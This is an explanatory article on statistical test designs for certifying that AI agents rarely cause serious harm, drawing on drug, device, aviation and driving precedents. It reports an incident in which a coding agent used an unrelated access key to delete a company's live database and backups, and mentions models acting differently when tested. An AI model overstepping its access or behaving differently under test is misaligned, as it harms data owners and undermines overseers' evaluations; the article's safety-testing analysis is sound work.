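# Statistical designs for proving rare-failure safety of AI agents before deployment

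## What has to be proved, and the statistics behind it

Rare-failure testing is meant to show, before release, that an AI agent seldom does serious harm, and does so no more often than the people who now do the same work. The main difficulty is observing enough jobs to measure such a low failure rate. If people destroy a customer's data once in ten thousand jobs, a tester can watch an agent finish a thousand jobs without incident and still have little idea whether it is safer than they are. Medical researchers have faced the same difficulty for decades, because some side effects occur in only one patient in many thousands, and most of the terms used to discuss it come from drug and device trials.

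An AI agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, with little or no step-by-step human direction. These actions include creating files, acting on the web and delegating work to other agents (*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, 2026). Developers build an agent by connecting a general-purpose AI model to tools such as a memory, a web browser and a computer interface, so that it can plan and act in repeated steps (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) points out that an agent can cause harm directly. A chatbot often does so through a person, for instance one who runs malicious code it wrote.

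### What counts as a failure

On April 24, 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, the agent (Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model) was working in a staging environment, a test copy of the software. It hit a problem with its credentials, found an access key in an unrelated file, and used the key to delete cloud storage that turned out to hold the live data. The deletion took nine seconds and also erased the backups.

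The deletion looked irrecoverable at first, and the company's founder wrote that they were rebuilding records from payment data, calendars and email. Then the cloud provider restored the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. A tester counting irrecoverable losses would have scored the event as a failure on the first day and removed it later, though the agent's actions hadn't changed. So a usable definition needs a time limit (say, data still missing after 30 days) and someone with the authority to rule on doubtful cases. It also has to make clear that the outcome measures the agent together with its surroundings, since good backups can make deleted data recoverable.

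A failure count is hard to interpret unless it is divided by exposure, the amount of operation in which a failure could have occurred. The unit of exposure might be a mile or an hour for a car, a patient-year for a drug, and a task for an office agent. The choice of unit can change which of two systems looks safer. Suppose an agent destroys data half as often per task as an engineer but works ten times as fast. Its failure rate is then half the engineer's per task but five times the engineer's per hour. If the company has a fixed amount of work, the rate per task tracks the total damage. If cheap labour leads the company to take on more work, total harm can rise even while the rate per task falls.

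### Counting failures in the ticket example

In this invented example, a company wants an agent to take over its engineers' database-maintenance tickets, which are requests to free up disk space, remove old records or change the layout of a table. The engineers permanently destroy data on 1 ticket in 10,000, and that rate is the human baseline. The company considers twice the baseline, 2 in 10,000, unacceptable. The developers hope their agent achieves half the baseline, 0.5 in 10,000. These figures were chosen for easy arithmetic and are not estimates of how real engineers or agents perform.

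The simplest model of a test treats every ticket as the toss of a heavily loaded coin. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, a technical report on testing AI systems for automatic trains, sets it up as a Bernoulli experiment: draw a case at random, run it, and record "passed" or "failed", with failure probability p. If n tickets are independent and share the same p, the number of failures X follows the binomial distribution:

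P(X = k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · pᵏ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

When p is tiny and n is large, the Poisson distribution gives practically the same answer and needs only the expected number of failures, λ = n · p:

P(X = k) = e^(−λ) · λᵏ / k!

The Poisson form also works when exposure is continuous, such as miles or hours, with λ equal to the failure rate times the exposure. At the engineers' rate, 10,000 tickets give λ = 1, so the chance of seeing no failures is e^(−1), or about 37%. At the unacceptable rate, 1,000 tickets give λ = 0.2, so an agent that should not be released still has an 82% chance of completing them without a failure.

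Both models make assumptions that are hard to meet with agents. One is that each kind of case is as common in the test as in the real work. Wiesbrock illustrates this with a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. Testing it on 900 cat pictures and 100 dog pictures gives an accuracy of 94%, the opposite mix gives 86%, and the actual ratio of cats to dogs in Germany gives 90.7%. The distortion can be far larger when failures are rare. Suppose that a tenth of the tickets are changes to a table's layout, and that the agent destroys data 4.1 times in 10,000 on these and 0.1 times in 10,000 on all others. Its true overall rate is then 0.5 in 10,000, just as the developers hoped. A test in which half the tickets were layout changes would put the rate at about 2.1, over the limit, and a test with none would put it at 0.1.

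The independence assumption may also fail. A thousand near-copies of one ticket may provide little more evidence than a single ticket, because a model that misreads one will probably misread them all. The agent may also behave differently when it can tell that it is being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real deployment. If the agent does behave differently, the p estimated in the test is not the p in deployment, and adding more test tickets does not help.

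### The burden of proof

A statistical test starts from a null hypothesis, an assumption we keep unless the data give strong enough evidence against it. In a typical drug trial against placebo, the null hypothesis is that the drug has no effect. In a safety test, it should be that the agent is unsafe, which in the ticket example means a true failure rate of 2 in 10,000 or more. The developer then has to produce enough evidence to reject that hypothesis, and a shortage of evidence counts against release.

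This setup means the test controls the probability of false certification, which is passing a system whose true failure rate is above the limit. *agent-risk* (2026), a paper on risk assessment for changes to AI agents, defines the "size" of a procedure as its largest probability of certifying an agent across all situations in which the agent is too harmful. The worst case matters because nobody knows the true rate in advance. A design also needs power, the probability that it passes a system that is safe enough, because a rule could avoid false certification entirely by rejecting every agent, which would give it zero power.

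The usual tool is the upper confidence bound, the highest failure rate still compatible with the data at a stated confidence, here 95%. After k failures in n tickets, the bound is the failure rate p at which the chance of k or fewer failures is exactly 5%. At any higher rate, that chance is smaller. The company certifies the agent if the bound is below 2 in 10,000. With no failures, the bound is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three.

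Take a test of 50,000 tickets. Four failures give an upper bound of 1.83 in 10,000, and the agent passes. Five give 2.10, and it does not. The Poisson formula then supplies the chance of passing for any true rate:

| True rate per 10,000 tickets | Expected failures in 50,000 tickets | Chance of passing (4 failures or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the developers' hope) | 2.5 | 89% |
| 1 (same as the engineers) | 5 | 44% |
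| 1.5 | 7.5 | 13% |
| 2 (unacceptable) | 10 | 2.9% |

The false-certification risk is 2.9%, below 5%, and the power is 89% if the agent is as good as its developers hope. But an agent only as safe as the engineers it replaces would fail the test more often than not. Fifty thousand tickets are too few to reliably distinguish a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 from 2 in 10,000, and under this design the uncertainty counts against the developer.

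The number of tickets required also depends heavily on how the bound is calculated. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certification scheme for AI regulation built on Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far an observed average can stray from the true one. The paper acknowledges that the formula is notoriously conservative, so developers may have to retrain or abandon systems that are safe enough. To bring the bound down to 2 in 10,000 with no failures, the one-sided Hoeffding formula requires about 37 million tickets, while the binomial calculation requires about 15,000. Hoeffding's inequality is a poor choice for rare failures because it doesn't use the fact that a tiny failure probability also means a tiny variance. The binomial calculation also applies when the feared outcome is the agent's success. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) studies certificates that bound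 the probability that an agent completes a multi-step task within a limited number of attempts, which matters for deployment when the agent has dangerous capabilities.

At 95% confidence, the procedure passes an unsafe agent at most 5% of the time. This does not mean that a certified agent has a 95% chance of being safe, though *Bounding the Black Box* comes close to saying so when it describes the remaining 5% as a probability that the true rate exceeds the certified threshold. The share of unsafe agents among those that pass also depends on what developers submit. Suppose nine out of ten agents sent for the 50,000-ticket test have a true failure rate of 2 in 10,000, and the tenth has a rate of 0.5 in 10,000. The procedure passes 2.9% of the bad agents and 89% of the good ones, so about 23% of the certified agents are unacceptable.

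### Three claims about safety

Many comparisons of AI with people find "no significant difference", which is a weak result and close to worthless for rare failures. Statisticians conventionally call a difference significant when chance alone would produce one at least as large less than 5% of the time. A study can miss that threshold because the two groups are alike or because it was small. In *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, Altman and Bland (1995) considered misreading such results a far greater problem than treating every significant result as important.

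Suppose the company gives 1,000 tickets to the agent and 1,000 to the engineers, and the engineers destroy nothing. The difference would be significant on Fisher's exact test, the standard test for small counts, only if the agent caused at least six data losses. An agent ten times as destructive as the engineers would cause one loss on average in such a study, and would cause six or more in fewer than one in a thousand studies. The study would almost certainly find "no significant difference", and the developer could make that result even more likely by running a smaller study.

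*Humans vs. Machines* (2026) avoids this mistake in comparing AI agents with people at reverse engineering, which means working out what a piece of software does from the finished program. It notes that "a difference test cannot show that two groups are the same", and instead tests whether the data can rule out that an agent scores more than one point below the best human group on a scale of understanding. This reverses the burden of proof, as a safety test should, but it also requires deciding how much worse is too much.

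A developer might want to establish any of three things, and they are easy to run together.

The simplest claim to prove is a fixed-limit claim, which states that the agent's failure rate is below a set number, 2 in 10,000 in the example. Proving it requires testing only the agent. Medical device regulation has a similar approach. *Design Considerations for Pivotal Clinical Investigations*, a set of slides from the US Food and Drug Administration, lists one-arm studies, which have no comparison group, alongside "performance goals".

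A noninferiority claim is that the agent is worse than people by no more than a set amount, called the noninferiority margin. Choosing the margin is a judgment about acceptable harm. The European Medicines Agency's draft *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025) applies the idea to side effects under the heading "non-inferior safety", where the aim is to show that a treatment does not increase the risk of an adverse reaction by an unacceptable amount. With a margin of 1 in 10,000, the company would calculate a confidence interval for the agent's rate minus the engineers' rate and require the whole interval to lie below that margin. The agency's usual standard is a two-sided 95% interval, which limits the risk of a false pass to 2.5%, half of what a one-sided 95% bound allows.

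A superiority claim is that the agent is better than people, so the whole interval has to lie below zero.

In the ticket example, the two claims set the same threshold only if the engineers' real rate is 1 in 10,000, because adding the margin of 1 in 10,000 then gives the fixed limit of 2 in 10,000. If their real rate is 0.3 in 10,000, an agent at 1.5 is under the fixed limit but worse than the engineers by more than the margin. If the engineers destroy data on 5 tickets in 10,000, an agent at 4 is better than they are but still at twice the limit. An agent that is safer than a human may therefore not be safe enough, and a company that cares about both has to test both.

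Superiority also takes many more tickets to prove than noninferiority. If the agent's true rate is 0.5 in 10,000 and the engineers' is 1, a superiority trial has to resolve a gap of 0.5 in 10,000. The gap for a noninferiority trial is 1.5, the distance from the true difference to the margin. The number of tickets needed grows roughly with the inverse square of the gap, so proving the agent better takes about nine times as many tickets as proving it not unacceptably worse.

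### Fixing the design in advance

Drug and device trials settle these choices before the first patient enrols. The *SPIRIT 2025 statement*, a checklist of 34 minimum items for a randomised trial's protocol, covers the comparator and the reason for choosing it, whether the trial aims to show superiority or noninferiority, and each outcome with its exact measurement and time point. It also covers how harms will be defined and assessed, the sample size with every assumption behind it, the statistical analysis, and any rules for stopping early. In its 2013 guidance on device trials, the FDA asks for null and alternative hypotheses that match the maker's intended label claim. It also asks that the device stay standardised throughout, which for an agent would mean keeping the same model, instructions and tools. The FDA warns that changing endpoints during a trial may make the results difficult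 to interpret. In the ticket example, a small change would reverse the result, because an agent that destroys data on five tickets in 50,000 fails by only one. It would pass if somebody then successfully argued that one of the five databases was technically recoverable.

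## Failure-free testing against a fixed limit

The simplest way to prove that an agent's failure rate is below a fixed limit is to run it on a set number of tasks and pass it only if nothing goes wrong. If each task fails with probability p, then n independent tasks all go well with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. After a clean run, the 95% upper confidence bound is the p that solves:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. That is where the rule of three comes from. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out for doctors in a 1983 paper, *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?*

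*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2002) revisits one of their examples, a contrast dye, which makes organs show up on X-rays. The dye had caused no reactions in 167 patients, against a known rate of 15 in 10,000. The rule of three puts the upper bound on the dye's reaction rate at about 180 in 10,000, twelve times the known rate. Even at the known rate, 167 patients in a row would have no reaction 78% of the time.

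Surgeons had the same problem when keyhole operations became popular. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch (1995) applied the rule to published series of appendix and gallbladder removals, none of which reported a major blood-vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. The upper bound on the rate of such injuries ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. Eypasch thought it premature, or even irresponsible, to call such an operation the method of choice based on a single study.

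In the ticket example, the company could certify the agent if it handles about 15,000 tickets without destroying anything, which would bound its failure rate at the company's limit of 2 in 10,000. Bounding the rate at 1 in 10,000, the engineers' own rate, would take about 30,000 such tickets.

This limits the chance of false certification to 5%, but it also fails many good agents. An agent with the rate its developers hope for, 0.5 in 10,000, causes 0.75 data losses on average in 15,000 tickets, so its chance of causing none and passing is e^(−0.75), or about 47%. An agent as safe as the engineers passes only 22% of the time. To have a 90% chance of passing, an agent would need a true rate of about 0.07 in 10,000, roughly 1/28 of the limit.

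Developers whose good agent fails will want to try again, but allowing retests also gives unacceptable agents more chances to pass. If developers submit an unacceptable agent for a fresh 15,000-ticket test ten times, each time after a change that makes no difference, its chance of passing at least once is 40%.

### Allowing some failures

The company can make a good agent more likely to pass by running more tickets and allowing a few failures. In each row below, an agent that fails at the unacceptable rate of 2 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing.

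| Failures allowed | Tickets needed | Chance of passing at 0.5 in 10,000 | Chance of passing at 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15,000 | 47% | 22% |
| 1 | 23,700 | 67% | 31% |
| 2 | 31,500 | 79% | 39% |
| 3 | 38,800 | 87% | 46% |
| 4 | 45,800 | 92% | 52% |

Tripling the number of tickets roughly doubles the power. A plan that tolerates four destroyed databases is no more likely to pass an unacceptable agent than one that tolerates none. The zero-failure plan needs fewer tickets, but it leaves the developers with a higher risk that a good agent fails.

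The company has to choose its row before the test. Suppose it plans for 15,000 clean tickets, sees one failure, and then extends the test to 23,700 because that row allows one failure. The chance of certifying an unacceptable agent rises from 5% to about 7.6%, because the agent now has two ways to pass. Sequential designs allow several checks of the data by setting a stricter passing standard for each check than a single test would need.

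### Fixed limits in drug and device approval

Drug regulators accept fairly loose bounds before approval. The European Medicines Agency's *ICH Topic E 1 Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline shared with American and Japanese regulators, covers drugs taken for more than six months to treat non-life-threatening conditions. Regulators anticipate about 1,500 patients in total, with 300 to 600 taking the drug for six months and 100 for a year. If none of those 100 has a serious adverse event, regulators treat this as reasonable assurance that the one-year rate is at most 3%, the bound given by the rule of three at n = 100.

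Even if all 1,500 patients stay free of some side effect, the upper bound on its rate is 2 in 1,000. The guideline therefore states that trials before approval are not expected to characterise events rarer than about 1 in 1,000 patients. The engineers' baseline in the ticket example is a tenth of that rate. Regulators can accept this gap partly because they keep collecting reports after approval. Japan accepted as few as 500 patients for this reason. The guideline calls for more patients in some cases, such as when similar drugs have caused a specific serious harm or when the drug's benefit is small.

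The requirement for 100 patients over a full year addresses a weakness of simple exposure counts. Twelve hundred patients who take a drug for one month provide 100 patient-years, but they can't reveal a harm that first appears in the ninth month. Similarly, an agent that keeps notes from one ticket to the next could slowly fill them with mistakes, and a test of 45,800 tickets that each start from a clean memory would not reveal this.

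The closest medical precedent for the ticket test is the approval of artificial heart valves. *The Story of OPC* (Grunkemeier, 2023) reports that the US Food and Drug Administration proposed randomised trials for new valves at a workshop in 1993. The manufacturers' association proposed comparing each new valve with the complication rates of valves already in use, which it called objective performance criteria (OPC). The agency adopted the association's proposal in its 1994 guidance, using published data on more than 10,000 patients and 45,000 valve-years (a valve-year is one valve in one patient for one year).

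A new valve had to have complication rates significantly below twice these averages. The doctors who suggested the factor of two described their criteria as "arbitrary". For a complication with an average rate of 1.2% a year, a 5% risk of false certification and 80% power, the plan requires 800 valve-years. Over that period, a valve at the average rate would average 9.6 complications, and a valve at the limit would average 19.2. If the regulator passes any valve with 12 or fewer, the average valve passes 83% of the time and the valve at the limit 5.6%, close to the intended 80% and 5%.

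In the ticket example, the company's limit is also twice the baseline, but data losses are far rarer than valve complications. So to give an agent that only matches the engineers a similar chance of passing, the company would need about 97,200 tickets, with up to 12 failures allowed.

In *One-year outcomes associated with a novel stented bovine pericardial aortic bioprosthesis*, Sabik, Rao and colleagues (2018) followed 864 patients with a new heart valve for 904 valve-years. They counted only complications more than 30 days after surgery, which left 834 valve-years. The limit for blood clots on the valve was 0.4% a year. No clots occurred in that time, so by the rule of three the upper bound was 0.36%, just under the limit. A single clot would have raised the bound to 0.57%, above the limit.

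The valve did exceed the limits for bleeding. Patients had major bleeds at a rate of 2.5% a year, with an upper bound of 3.6%, against a limit of 1.8%. But 17 of the 21 major bleeds occurred in patients taking blood thinners for existing conditions, and Sabik and colleagues attribute the excess to those conditions and the length of follow-up. They may well be right, but a trial without a control group can't settle the matter, because the limit comes from other patients, treated at other times. The company faces the same problem if it takes its limit from last year's tickets and tests the agent on this year's, because a change in the tickets' difficulty could make a good agent fail or a bad one pass.

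Setting a fixed limit also requires a track record to derive it from. *Considerations and recommendations for the introduction of objective performance criteria* (2016) notes that the FDA accepted such criteria for surgical valves but traditionally required stricter evidence, including randomised trials, for valves inserted through a catheter. Software companies that have never counted how often their engineers destroy data similarly lack the record needed to set a limit.

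Grunkemeier judges the heart valve criteria a success. Only one approved valve has left the market because of complications after surgery. That valve had not gone through the test because its maker got it approved as a supplement to an earlier product, and a later analysis found that it would have failed. This is encouraging, but withdrawals are a crude measure because a valve could be somewhat worse than average for years and stay on sale.

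When an international committee revised the criteria after 2012, it lowered the limits but dropped the requirement of statistical significance. The test still uses 800 valve-years of data, but a new valve now passes if its observed rate is below twice the average. This removes most of the protection against false certification, because a valve whose true rate is exactly at the limit will pass about half the time.

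### When the limit is extremely low

The number of tasks needed is inversely proportional to the limit, which is a serious obstacle in aviation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, discuss the requirement that critical systems in civil aircraft have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. They don't consider this excessive, because across 1,000 aircraft over 30 years it still leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure from each system.

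In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated how long testing for this kind of requirement would take. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission fails on average once in ten billion hours. Waiting for a single failure would take 1.14 million years with one copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running in parallel, and one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

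An alternative is to find and repair faults, then extrapolate from the improvement, but this can take impractically long. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli reanalysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after its first repair and on fewer than 1 in 1,000 after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years to show up. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each later repair takes longer to reach and improves reliability by less. In their data from a command and control system, the mean time to failure rose less than fourfold while total testing time rose nearly twelvefold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, possibly a worse one.

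Kalra and Paddock (2016) did a similar calculation for driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study. American drivers were involved in about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Driverless cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their rate is lower. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. This clean-sheet plan also has low power, since cars twice as safe as human drivers would complete the distance without a death only 22% of the time.

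Office agents are easier to test than aircraft software or cars. The limit in the ticket example, 2 in 10,000, is much less demanding than one in a billion, and testers can run many copies of an agent faster than real time. Butler and Finelli accept that testing can work even for extremely low limits if a system receives few inputs in actual use and testers can run through them quickly. At ten minutes per ticket, a hundred copies of the agent could finish 45,800 tickets in a little over three days.

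Checking the results may take longer than producing them, as Butler and Finelli also point out. At five minutes per ticket, a person would need about two working years to check all 45,800. A program could compare each database before and after, but many of the tickets ask the agent to delete old records, so the program would need to know which deletions were correct.

### Similar tasks count for less

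All of these figures assume independent tickets. The company probably doesn't have 45,800 distinct tickets, so it may write fewer and vary the names, dates and table sizes, but the resulting near-copies are not independent. Running one ticket many times has the same drawback, even if randomness in the model makes its actions differ from run to run.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If n cases come in groups of m similar ones, the effective sample size is:

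n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here ρ is the correlation between outcomes within a group. Every case counts in full when ρ = 0, and each group counts as a single case when ρ = 1. Suppose the company writes 1,832 original tickets and produces 25 versions of each, for 45,800 in total. With a modest ρ of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4 and the effective sample size is about 13,500, which is too small to certify the agent even if it destroyed nothing.

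*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) recommends this formula only as a first approximation, because it corrects the variance of an average and does not give exact probabilities. A more careful approach is a beta-binomial model, which lets each group of tickets have its own failure rate. Under that model, again with groups of 25 and a ρ of 0.1, an unacceptable agent has a 23% chance of passing the 15,000-ticket test with no failures allowed, while the company would think the chance was 5%.

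ρ is hard to estimate because a test without failures provides no information about whether failures cluster. The company could measure how much smaller mistakes cluster, such as deleting the wrong temporary file, and assume that data losses cluster to the same degree. Or it could assume a high value of ρ and run the extra tickets this requires. The safest course is to write more original tickets and fewer variations.

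Published results often omit the information readers need to make this correction. Kaur's example is the model card, or public technical description, for Claude 2, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 test prompts had led to a response more harmful than a standard refusal. Anthropic had sampled five responses per prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not say how many were harmful. We can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes lead to harm, but not the share of responses that are harmful, which is closer to what users experience.

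### How far a clean result should move belief

Besides the upper bound, someone deciding whether to release an agent may want to know how much a failure-free test should change their mind. Kaur studies this for red-team evaluations, in which testers try to make a model behave harmfully.

Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model is unsafe and has a harm rate of p_u. Under the other, it is acceptable and has a lower rate, p_s. After n independent prompts without harm, the odds that the model is unsafe change by the factor:

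Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

The numerator raised to the power n is the chance that an unsafe model produces no failures, and the denominator raised to the same power is that chance for an acceptable model. If the two are nearly equal, Λ₀ is close to 1 and a failure-free result is weak evidence that the model is acceptable. The table applies this to a benchmark (a fixed set of test prompts) with 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, which is one of the most widely cited benchmarks. Kaur's figures assume that the acceptable model is half as harmful as the unsafe one. The last column also assumes a 50% prior probability that the model is unsafe.

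| Unsafe model's harm rate | Chance it gives 520 clean results | Λ₀ | Belief that the model is unsafe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.07 | 7% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95% | 0.97 | 49% |

The same result, zero failures in 520 prompts, is strong evidence about common harms but practically none about rare ones. Kaur also compares it with a single observed failure. At a harm rate of 1 in 1,000, one failure is stronger evidence than zero failures, and it favours the unsafe hypothesis. At 1 in 100, zero failures is the stronger evidence, by a factor of 1.4 on Kaur's logarithmic scale. Both results then favour the acceptable model, because an unsafe model would be expected to produce about five failures.

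For an agent, Λ₀ is the false-certification risk divided by the power. In the 15,000-ticket test, an agent that fails on 2 in 10,000 tickets has a 5% chance of finishing without a failure, and one that fails on 0.5 in 10,000 has a 47% chance, so Λ₀ is about 0.11. If, as before, nine out of ten submitted agents are unacceptable and the tenth is as good as its developers hope, then 49% of the agents that pass this test are unacceptable, compared with 23% for the 50,000-ticket test that allowed four failures.

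Kaur rearranges the formula to find the lowest harm rate for which a benchmark of a given size can provide useful evidence. With at most 100,000 independent prompts, an acceptable rate half the unsafe one, and a requirement that the odds at least halve, that rate is about 1.4 in 100,000. Below it, even a perfect result doesn't meet the requirement. Kaur concludes that developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks for such harms and look for other kinds of evidence.

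The boundary depends on those choices, most of all on the number of prompts. With ten million independent prompts, the boundary would be a hundred times lower. Halving the odds is a weak standard for a serious harm. If a regulator starts from even odds and considers an unsafe release a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay, the odds have to fall by a factor of 100. For a harm rate of 1 in 10,000, that takes about 92,000 clean prompts. The limit in the ticket example is well above Kaur's boundary, so testing is feasible there, though expensive.

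Kaur then audited eight existing evaluation suites, the largest of which had 2,100 prompts. Seven of the eight are big enough to keep false certification below 5% for a harm rate of 1 in 100, but none is big enough for 1 in 1,000. A model with the lower harm rate would produce no harmful responses on the largest suite 12% of the time, and on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time. The suites do worse when used to compare two models. If one model has a harm rate of 1% and the other 0.5%, the suites have a 15% to 59% chance of detecting the difference, and 80% power would take about 3,700 prompts per model.

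Kaur assumed the harm rates, so these figures concern only the size of the suites. The suites also measure different things, and one checks whether models wrongly refuse harmless requests. Benchmark prompts can also be unlike ordinary use. Kaur compared the prompts of AdvBench and another benchmark with about 9,000 real user queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. This may matter less for deliberate attacks, which are also unlike ordinary use, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmark prompts with.

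Skilled testers may need far fewer trials. In an example with percentages Kaur invented for illustration, an expert who spends a week attacking a model succeeds 90% of the time if the model is unsafe and 10% of the time if it is acceptable. If the expert fails, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine, the same reduction as about 4,400 clean benchmark prompts would give at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000. To use this method, a developer would have to measure the expert's success rate on a model known to be unsafe and estimate it for an acceptable one, which is harder. The week of attacks also counts as only one trial, however many prompts it contains, because the expert learns from each response before writing the next.

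### Harm that takes several steps

Some harms occur only if an agent completes several steps. To permanently destroy a customer's data, an agent might have to find an access key it shouldn't have, use it on the live system, delete the database and erase the backups. The full sequence may be too rare to observe, so testers can start the agent from a prepared state before each step and see whether it completes that step.

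*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* examines what can be inferred when the agent fails every such test. Its main example uses published results for two early Gemini models on a four-step task, part of an evaluation of whether a model could copy and sustain itself without help. Each model made ten attempts at each step and failed all 40. The aim is to find how many attempts the agent could make in deployment with 97.5% confidence that its chance of completing the task is at most 1%.

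The number of attempts that the 40 clean results cover depends on how much progress the agent loses when it fails. They cover 169 attempts if every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the steps it has already completed.

The calculation is a variation on the rule of three. Setting (1 − p)⁴⁰ = 0.025 gives p ≈ 8.8%, the highest success rate per step compatible with 40 failures if all four steps are equally hard. An agent that loses its progress after a failure must succeed four times in a row. The probability of doing so is about 6 in 100,000 from any given starting point, and a run of four can start at only seven points in ten attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the four successes can fall anywhere in the ten attempts, which allows 210 combinations.

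The gap widens as the agent makes more attempts. To show that a four-step task has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of completion within a million attempts, testers would need about 1,200 clean results if failures erase all progress, but about 16 million if progress is kept.

This gives the company a practical reason to control what its agent carries over between tickets. If each ticket starts with a fresh memory and new, temporary credentials, the agent has to complete the harmful sequence within one ticket. But if it can store an access key on Monday and use it on Thursday, its progress accumulates across tickets, and the same failure-free test results justify letting it handle far fewer of them.

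The calculation relies on the strong assumptions that the agent's chance of completing a step in deployment never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever has happened before, and that there is no other route to the same harm. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* gives a simple case in which the first assumption fails. Suppose some hidden condition, such as an unusually permissive instruction, holds in 1% of deployments and makes every step succeed, while in all other deployments every step fails. Tests of single steps, each in a fresh deployment, would find a 1% success rate. For a two-step task with two attempts, multiplying the rates gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of completion, but the true chance is 1 in 100.

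## Accident records of people and of driverless cars

The limit in the ticket example is twice the engineers' failure rate, so any error in that rate carries over to the limit. A real company would have to measure the rate, and rare human failures are about as hard to count as an agent's.

### Measuring how often people fail

The obvious way to estimate the baseline is to divide the number of past incidents by the amount of work done. Suppose the company recorded 5 destroyed databases in 50,000 tickets. That is 1 in 10,000, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.3 to 2.3 in 10,000, so twice the baseline could be anywhere from 0.6 to 4.7 in 10,000. Road-safety researchers have far more data, since American police recorded 5.9 million crashes in 2022 alone. Waymo, which runs the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, calculates that once the human record covers 100 million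 miles, adding more miles barely reduces the uncertainty in the comparison with its own fleet. Nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from the fleet's small number of crashes.

Researchers can also watch people work. In naturalistic driving studies, they fit cars with cameras and sensors and record ordinary trips, which captures minor crashes that drivers never report. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), points out that such data are less widely available than police records and may cover only one place and period. Observation also suits common errors better than rare ones. To see ten data losses at the engineers' rate, the company would have to watch about 100,000 tickets. Engineers who know that someone is watching may also take more care.

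Researchers can use a simulator to give people and an agent the same emergency. This measures the chance of failure once the emergency has arisen, so they also need to know how often it arises. If engineers mishandle 2% of simulated backup failures, and a backup fails on 1 ticket in 200, backup failures alone cause a loss on 1 ticket in 10,000. The weakness is that people in a simulator know nothing real is at stake and usually expect trouble.

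Where nobody has kept records, safety engineers use tables of human error rates. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which Swain and Guttmann set out in a 1983 handbook for American nuclear regulators, splits a job into steps and gives each a nominal error probability. Someone who ticks off the items on a written list of more than ten skips any given item about 3 times in 1,000, compared with about 10 times in 1,000 for someone who doesn't tick them off. A second person who checks routine work misses about 1 error in 10.

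The Human Error Assessment and Reduction Technique (HEART), which J. C. Williams developed in Britain in the 1980s, rates whole tasks. Its nominal error probability is 0.0004 for a completely familiar, highly practised routine task, 0.003 for changing a system's state by following a procedure with some checking, and 0.16 for a complex task that demands a high level of understanding and skill. The assessor then adjusts for bad conditions:

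P = P₀ · [(E₁ − 1) · a₁ + 1] · [(E₂ − 1) · a₂ + 1] · …

P₀ is the nominal probability. Each E is the largest factor by which a condition can multiply errors (11 for a shortage of time), and each a is the assessor's judgement, from 0 to 1, of how far that condition applies.

Suppose the company treats a ticket as a change of state under a procedure, with time pressure at a tenth of its full strength. The error probability doubles to 0.006. If a colleague's check misses a tenth of the errors and backups rescue five databases out of six, the engineers lose data on 1 ticket in 10,000. An assessor who put the time pressure at three tenths would get 2 in 10,000, which is the company's limit. If the colleague tends to misread tickets in the same way as the first engineer, THERP's rule for high dependence raises the chance of a missed error from 0.1 to (1 + 0.1)/2 = 0.55. With time pressure at a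 tenth, the engineers would then lose data on 5.5 tickets in 10,000. Assessors can use the tables to help find the weak steps in a procedure, but the tables are too coarse to distinguish a safe agent from an unacceptable one.

### Distortions in the human record

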